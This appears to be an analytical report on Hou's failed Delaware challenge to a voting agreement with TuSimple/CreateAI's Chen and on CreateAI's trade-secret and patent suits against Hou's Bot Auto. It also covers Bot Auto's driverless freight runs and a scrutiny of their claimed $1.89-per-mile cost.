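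Fioravanti included two other pieces of evidence that help Hou in his account of the facts, but did not return to them in his analysis. Before the signing, Chen and Yunli Liu had discussed whether Hou would give up his voting rights for two years, but had not yet decided which document would do this. In April 2024, Lu wrote to the directors who set executive pay about the two-year arrangement's approaching end and the risk of activist shareholders. Lu would have had little reason to worry about the proxy ending if Chen could keep directing Hou's votes indefinitely.

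Hou also relied on a clause in the proxy that forbids White Marble to enter into any other voting agreement over the shares. He argued that, given this clause, it would have been absurd to sign a separate voting agreement on the same day. Fioravanti replied that the documents had different titles, signature pages and termination clauses, but those differences don't explain why the proxy forbids other voting agreements. The ban may have been meant to stop Hou from making a rival deal with an outsider.

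Fioravanti asked why Hou, with at least three law firms advising him, would sign a voting agreement that only repeated the proxy for the same two years. The overlap does not prove that anyone meant the voting agreement to last longer, because Gunderson's drafts gave both documents the same duration. The voting agreement therefore duplicated the proxy from the start, perhaps as a backup. But Hou still had to overcome the wording of the agreement he had signed, and he had no draft, email or term sheet that limited it to two years.

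### Hou's other arguments

A contract needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange, but courts do not ask whether the exchange was fair. White Marble argued that the voting agreement had no consideration if it stood alone. Fioravanti held that a shareholder's promise to vote as someone else directs is itself valid consideration, and that one exchange can support several promises.

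Hou also said that there was no real agreement because he had intended only a two-year term. Under Delaware law, consent depends on what people sign and say rather than what they privately intend, and both sides had signed the same text.

As a fallback, Hou asked the court to rewrite the voting agreement to correct a mistake. To prove a mistake shared by both sides, he needed clear and convincing evidence of a specific earlier agreement that the document had failed to record; to prove a mistake of his own, he had to show that Chen knew about it and kept quiet. Fioravanti found neither. Hou's lawyers had received the drafts and the signed copies and had raised no objection in two years, during which TuSimple repeatedly told investors that the voting agreement would end only by mutual consent. Hou also acknowledged in his complaint that he had noticed a few days after the signing that the voting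 agreement had no two-year limit, and said he was not concerned because he read the documents together.

The fraud claim had a lower standard of proof, since Hou only had to show that it was more likely true than not. He said that Lu and Alice Lu had assured him the video would solve the two-year problem. Fioravanti found no false statement about the voting agreement and no sign that Chen meant to deceive him. He also found that Hou could not reasonably have relied on a spoken assurance that contradicted the written clause.

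Hou's last argument was about Gunderson's conduct. Professional rules forbid a lawyer to discuss a case with another lawyer's client without that lawyer's consent, and Alice Lu had gone to Hou's house when none of his lawyers was present. Fioravanti did not decide whether she broke the rule. He held that a breach would not by itself cancel a contract between two businessmen, and that disciplinary bodies enforce such rules. Hou's lawyers had also spoken to Gunderson on a call for about 40 minutes that evening without complaining about the visit.

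Hou's argument based on the promise to bring him back as chief technology officer also failed. His lawyers gave it three paragraphs, cited no law and did not answer Chen's reply. Fioravanti added that the promise depended on the internal investigation ending, and that nobody had shown it had.

### Hou's testimony and his attempt to sell

The case damaged Hou's credibility, particularly about his contact with lawyers. Hou and Song, like their lawyers, denied any contact between lawyer and client from the arrival of the drafts to the signing. Hou and Song also denied speaking to their lawyers during the visit. Fioravanti found this testimony not credible because Alice Lu's messages from the house and other records contradicted it. At his deposition, Hou had first indicated that he spoke to a Quinn lawyer about the proxy that day, then took it back. Song had deleted her call records and text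 messages for 9 November 2022 from her phone. Contact with lawyers was central to Hou's claim that he signed under pressure and without advice, but the findings do not make everything else he said untrue.

Hou had also taken a different view of his votes when he wanted to sell his shares. He and Song had been trying to sell through JP Morgan since January 2023. TuSimple kept Hou's trading window closed and treated him as an affiliate, someone close enough to controlling a company that US rules restrict their share sales. In December 2023, his lawyers asked Gunderson to confirm that the two documents left him with no voting power, and Gunderson did. His lawyers then demanded that TuSimple stop calling him an affiliate, since he had "neither voting power nor any decision-making authorities" over the shares. JP Morgan still refused to process the sale.

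The letter does not flatly contradict Hou's later case, because the proxy still had eleven months left, but it shows him relying on both documents when they suited him. By January 2024, he and Song were talking with their lawyers about possibly challenging the voting agreement. Chen argued at trial that Hou had accepted the agreement through his conduct. Fioravanti did not need to decide this because he had already found for Chen.

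### The final judgment and the 2025 annual meeting

The court entered judgment for Chen on 13 November 2025, declaring the voting agreement valid and still in force. According to CreateAI, White Marble did not appeal before the deadline. White Marble had also accused Chen of breaching his fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, but the court had postponed that claim to hear the voting dispute quickly. White Marble withdrew the claim on 30 December 2025 and can file it again.

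Because of this, no judge in Hou's case ruled on whether Chen had misused his control or whether the company could lawfully move its cash or technology to China. Fioravanti also did not decide whether the Sina executives' messages breached the security agreement. Camac's derivative suit raises some of the same questions about the move into games, and the parties had until 22 June 2026 to finish their arguments over dismissing it.

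The day before White Marble withdrew its claim, shareholders voted on the board. According to CreateAI (2026), each of the company's six candidates, including Chen and Lu, received about 333 million votes. Five rival candidates received about 23 million each. All six seats were up for election to one-year terms, so the staggered board had not taken effect.

Nearly all the Class B shares took part, and all but about 39 million of the votes present went to the company's candidates. Hou's Class B shares carry 120 million votes, so most of his votes must have gone to the board he had tried to remove, presumably on Chen's instructions. If all of Hou's votes had gone to the rivals, the company's candidates would still have won by at least 200 million to 157 million, although other shareholders might have voted differently if they had thought the contest was open.

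Hou may be able to weaken Chen's hold without Chen's consent by converting his Class B shares into Class A shares, which the company's charter lets any holder do at any time. He would give up about four-fifths of his votes, and the share of votes that Chen controls or directs would fall to about 43%. The judgment does not settle whether the voting agreement allows this. Even if it does, Chen would be back at about 53% with the votes of Sun Dream and Lu, based on the holdings CreateAI lists.

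## Bot Auto and the trade-secret suit against it

Hou founded Bot Auto in Houston in 2023 and was running it while he tried to recover his votes. He had been complaining about where TuSimple's assets were going when, in October 2024, TuSimple sued Bot Auto, accusing it of using TuSimple's trade secrets.

### From TuSimple to Bot Auto

Bot Auto's *Brief of Appellee* (2025), filed in a Texas appeals court, gives Hou's account of how the company began. He spent the weeks after his dismissal cooking, playing video games and buying domain names, including bot.auto. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Hou concluded that the technology behind it would let him build a self-driving truck faster and with fewer people. He decided to return to the industry in spring 2023 and started work that summer with 10 to 20 employees.

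TuSimple alleged that Hou registered the domain name and recruited its staff while he was still on its board, which he left in March 2023. Bot Auto largely concedes the domain name, though registering one is a small commitment. The recruiting claim is harder to settle. In early 2023, a TuSimple employee reported that Hou had sent him a message through a colleague, Lei Wang, telling him not to work hard because TuSimple was going to fail and Hou would start a new company. The law firm Skadden interviewed a dozen employees for TuSimple. According to Bot Auto, all but one said that Hou had not solicited or pressured them, and the exception had changed his story. But Hou's resignation from the board cut the inquiry short, so it did not clear him. Wang later became Bot Auto's chief technology officer, as Transport Topics' *Former TuSimple CEO Hou Scores Legal Victory Against Company* (2025) reported.

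By April 2025, Bot Auto employed 30 to 40 former TuSimple employees. It says Hou recruited none of them. TuSimple had laid some off, and those on H-1B work visas had to find a new job quickly or leave the country. Others approached Hou or came through another employer. More than 1,000 people had left TuSimple since December 2022, so a new truck company would have struggled to avoid hiring any of them. But some former TuSimple employees were now working on a rival system, which is the usual starting point for a trade-secret suit.

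Bot Auto raised $20 million in September 2024, when it first made its plans public. By April 2026 it had raised a total of $40 million and had 80 employees, 12 tractors and more than 25 contracted customers, according to FreightWaves' *Houston, We Have Liftoff* (2026). Lu testified that TuSimple had spent about $1.4 billion on its self-driving technology.

Bot Auto runs its own trucks between freight hubs and charges customers for haulage, while some other self-driving companies license their systems to trucking fleets. Hou says he aims to move freight consistently and safely for less per mile than a truck with a human driver. This aim goes back to a quarrel at TuSimple, where, by Bot Auto's account, Lu set prices well below cost because he thought investors wanted to see revenue. Hou took his objections to the board before he replaced Lu in March 2022.

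### What TuSimple said Bot Auto had taken

On 12 August 2024, a shareholder emailed TuSimple about a "teaser" that Bot Auto had sent to prospective investors. The shareholder, who Bot Auto says had ties to Chen, strongly suspected that Hou was using TuSimple's technology and urged the company to investigate. Lu hired an investigator, who photographed Bot Auto's trucks and confirmed that one with sensors was driving on public roads. TuSimple sued on 1 October in the new Texas Business Court.

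It claimed trade secrets in three areas: the sensors a truck uses to perceive its surroundings, the software that makes driving decisions, and the safety systems that take over when a part fails. It asked for damages and an order barring Bot Auto from using the technology or passing it on.

TuSimple's evidence was indirect. *Self-Driving Truck Company TuSimple Sues Co-Founder's New Venture Over Alleged Theft* (Torralva, 2024) reported that TuSimple relied partly on what Bot Auto had told investors about its capabilities. TuSimple also pointed to similarities between the two companies' trucks and argued that Bot Auto could not have progressed so quickly without TuSimple's secrets. Lu, TuSimple's only witness, admitted he had no evidence that any document went from TuSimple to Bot Auto. CreateAI's lawyer Christopher Kratovil later told the appeals court that there was no "smoking gun" but "a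 mountain of circumstantial evidence", according to *Traveling Oral Arguments* (Shrake, 2025).

Judge Sofia Adrogué held a first hearing the day after the filing and questioned why TuSimple needed an order so urgently. The two sides then agreed to an order barring Bot Auto from disseminating the disputed information until she could hear evidence. Because Bot Auto consented, the order is little indication of the strength of TuSimple's case.

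### Bot Auto's reply

Bot Auto denied using any of the technology. It mainly argued that Hou had built the new system on a different kind of AI, for which TuSimple's methods were useless.

TuSimple's trucks used convolutional neural networks, which learn to recognise patterns in an image's pixels. To train them, workers drew boxes around the people and vehicles in huge numbers of pictures. The company needed separate networks for camera images and for lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and more software to combine the results. Bot Auto uses a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. The transformer trains largely on its own, by predicting a hidden image in a sequence and getting feedback, and a single network can handle every kind of sensor data. Hou testified that even a copy of TuSimple's source code would be useless to him.

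Hou overstated how new this was. Bot Auto's lawyers wrote that the transformer architecture became publicly available in late 2022, but researchers at Google had published it in 2017. Lu also testified that TuSimple's Chinese operation had explored transformers, though Bot Auto says that work reached the US business only in 2023, after Hou's dismissal. Hou's claim about the tools around the network is stronger. He said TuSimple had needed 100 to 200 people for more than a year to build and maintain its software platform, while eight people at Bot Auto assembled theirs from open-source products in four months. That would explain some of the speed that TuSimple found suspicious.

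Bot Auto also said that it makes new employees certify that they have brought no confidential information with them, and that it monitors its code for bulk transfers. It offered TuSimple its entire source code to inspect, which was the most direct way to find copying, but says that TuSimple never looked.

Hou's testimony in Houston is in tension with his filings in California. A week after asking the federal court in California to keep TuSimple's technology out of China, he explained to the Texas court why that technology was worthless to Bot Auto. Both positions could be true, since a Chinese truck maker might want a system that Bot Auto had no use for. But the more outdated the technology was, the less its transfer to China would matter.

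Bot Auto's lawyers also told Torralva that the suit was meant to harm Bot Auto and help TuSimple in its fights with shareholders. In counterclaims filed on 30 December, Bot Auto said TuSimple had timed the suit to disrupt its fundraising. TuSimple did sue within weeks of the $20 million round, and it later cited the risk of litigation against Bot Auto when it opposed Hou's demand for liquidation. But TuSimple also had a commercial motive. When asked why the company had sued, Lu said its technology was valuable and it wanted to make money from it.

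### The rulings so far

According to the Texas Business Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a company seeking a temporary injunction in Texas must have a valid claim and show that it will probably win and that it faces imminent harm that money cannot repair. Adrogué heard Hou and Lu over two days in November 2024 and denied the injunction on 28 December without giving detailed findings. By then TuSimple had become CreateAI.

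The Fifteenth Court of Appeals upheld her decision on 15 September 2026. 600 Commerce, a blog on Texas business litigation, quotes its reasons. CreateAI had shown the types and exact positions of its sensors in a 2022 investor presentation, so the sensor array might be "no more secret than side-view mirrors of a traditional vehicle". CreateAI's system for labelling road data was of no use to Bot Auto, which did little labelling by hand. Every self-driving truck needs backup systems for safety. A shared requirement for steering would not show how either product met it.

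CreateAI had also pointed out that both companies sorted some data into "red" and "green" classes. According to *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026), the judges did not think this broad overlap showed copying of CreateAI's far more detailed scheme. They also doubted that the harm was irreparable, because a court could award CreateAI a reasonable royalty. CreateAI's wish to license its technology weakened its claim of irreparable harm, since a company that sells access to its secrets has already accepted that they can be priced.

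The appeal decided only whether Adrogué had abused her discretion on the evidence she had at that early stage. Much of that evidence came from Hou, whose new company's survival depended on the court believing him. The Delaware judge later rejected parts of his testimony about his lawyers, but in Texas CreateAI had called no engineer to contradict him on the technology.

Bot Auto asked the Business Court to dismiss CreateAI's trade-secret claims before trial, arguing that CreateAI had never properly separated its secrets from common practice and from what its own patents disclosed. According to CreateAI, the court refused on 2 February 2026 and moved the trial from March to 19 October. No trial outcome is on record. The court also declined to dismiss Bot Auto's counterclaims for bad faith, disparagement and interference with its business, but it threw out two requests for declarations that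 merely denied CreateAI's claims.

CreateAI is separately suing Bot Auto for patent infringement in federal court, which refused to dismiss the case on 18 February 2026. The patent suit may be more dangerous for Bot Auto because CreateAI does not have to prove that its technology was secret or that Bot Auto copied it. Bot Auto's argument that CreateAI had already disclosed its technology in more than 200 patents helps in the trade-secret case, but it is no defence if Bot Auto's trucks use what those patents cover.

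### Senator Hawley's question

What TuSimple had reportedly shared with Chinese companies also drew attention to Bot Auto. In his letter of 28 May 2025, Hawley (2025) asked the Justice Department what it had done to ensure that Bot Auto did not "engage in similar behavior". He described the company as staffed with former TuSimple employees and backed by Chinese capital, but did not name the investors or allege that Bot Auto had sent anything to China.

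A month earlier, Bot Auto had said in a brief to the Texas appeals court that after becoming TuSimple's chief executive, Hou met several possible truck manufacturers, including Volvo, Hyundai and Hydron, and shared information with them. According to the brief, he gave Hydron only what TuSimple regularly gave such companies, and none of the intellectual property that the security agreement restricted. This account is more specific than Hou's earlier denials and places him personally in the exchanges with Hydron. The brief goes too far in saying that the CFIUS investigation cleared him, because the settlement made no finding about him.

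The security agreement does not bind Bot Auto, although US export law does, and CFIUS could review a foreign investment in the company. Hawley's question therefore has some merit even without an allegation of wrongdoing, because the government's specific restrictions still applied to TuSimple, which was leaving the industry, but dozens of its former employees went to Bot Auto, which had signed no such agreement.

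### The driverless runs

Bot Auto first ran a truck on public roads with nobody aboard in the summer of 2025. The truck drove between two Houston hubs at sunset, in ordinary traffic and without remote assistance. FreightWaves' *One small step for Bot Auto, one giant leap for autonomous trucking* described it as a single test run, not a commercial service. Bot Auto had spent three months validating the truck for that route and would have to repeat the process for each new route. Hou said the company had spent only $41 million to get there, an amount he thought some competitors might spend in a week or two.

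He expected the first driverless commercial load to go between Houston and San Antonio, where Bot Auto was already hauling freight with a safety driver, but it went to the Dallas area. At 1:16 a.m. on 29 April 2026, a truck left a parking site in northeast Houston with a paid load booked through the freight broker Ryan Transportation. It reached Hutchins, just south of Dallas, at 4:57 a.m., after 231 miles on an interstate route. Nobody was in the cab or driving remotely. Grayson Brulte, an autonomous-vehicle analyst, followed and filmed the trip.

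The conditions suited the truck, which drove between hubs rather than to a customer's loading dock, at an hour when there is little traffic. Driving overnight also made commercial sense, since most drivers prefer to work by day and overnight loads are hard to place. The trip showed that Bot Auto could deliver a real load on time, but one night's driving is almost no evidence of how often its trucks would crash. Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* notes that no special rules apply to autonomous trucks and that operators certify their own safety.

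### The cost per mile

Bot Auto said the Dallas trip cost $1.89 a mile and earned the equivalent of $2.70 a mile. Over 231 miles, that is about $437 in costs and $624 in revenue.

| Estimate | Cost per mile |
|---|---|
| Bot Auto, without a driver | $1.89 |
| Bot Auto, with a driver | $3.78 |
| Average US truck in 2024, from the American Transportation Research Institute | $2.26 |
| Autonomous truck today, from Goldman Sachs | $8.60 |

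Axios lists what a trucking company's cost per mile normally covers: truck payments, insurance, fuel, maintenance, wages and tolls. Bot Auto published its figure of $1.89 without a breakdown, but the figure can hardly include the cost of developing the technology. If each of its 12 tractors drove 100,000 miles a year, a full workload for a long-haul truck, and each of its 80 employees cost only $100,000 a year, payroll alone would come to $6.67 a mile. The $1.89 is therefore best read as the cost of running one more trip with a system that investors have already paid for. The figure is useful to a company planning to add trucks, but it does not show that Bot Auto makes money.

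Differences in what counts as a cost may also explain much of the gap with Goldman Sachs, which expects autonomous trucks to become cheaper than human-driven ones only in 2028. Bot Auto's figure with a driver is also odd, because it implies that the driver adds $1.89 a mile, when the average truck costs $2.26 with the driver included. Bot Auto may be counting the safety drivers it uses for testing, who would cost more than ordinary truckers. The fairest comparison is between $1.89 and $2.26, though this sets one favourable trip against an industry average. However, Transport Topics' *Bot Auto Executes Fully Autonomous Freight Shipment in Texas* notes that fuel and insurance have become more expensive since 2024, so a human-driven truck probably cost more than $2.26 by the time of the run.

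In August 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* (Guthrie, 2026) reported that the company would now use remote assistants to improve safety. Remote assistants in this industry typically give the software guidance when it can't determine how to proceed, but they don't drive the truck, so using them need not break Hou's promise that nobody would drive the trucks by remote control. The assistants have to be paid, however, and their effect on the cost per mile will depend on how many trucks each one can look after.
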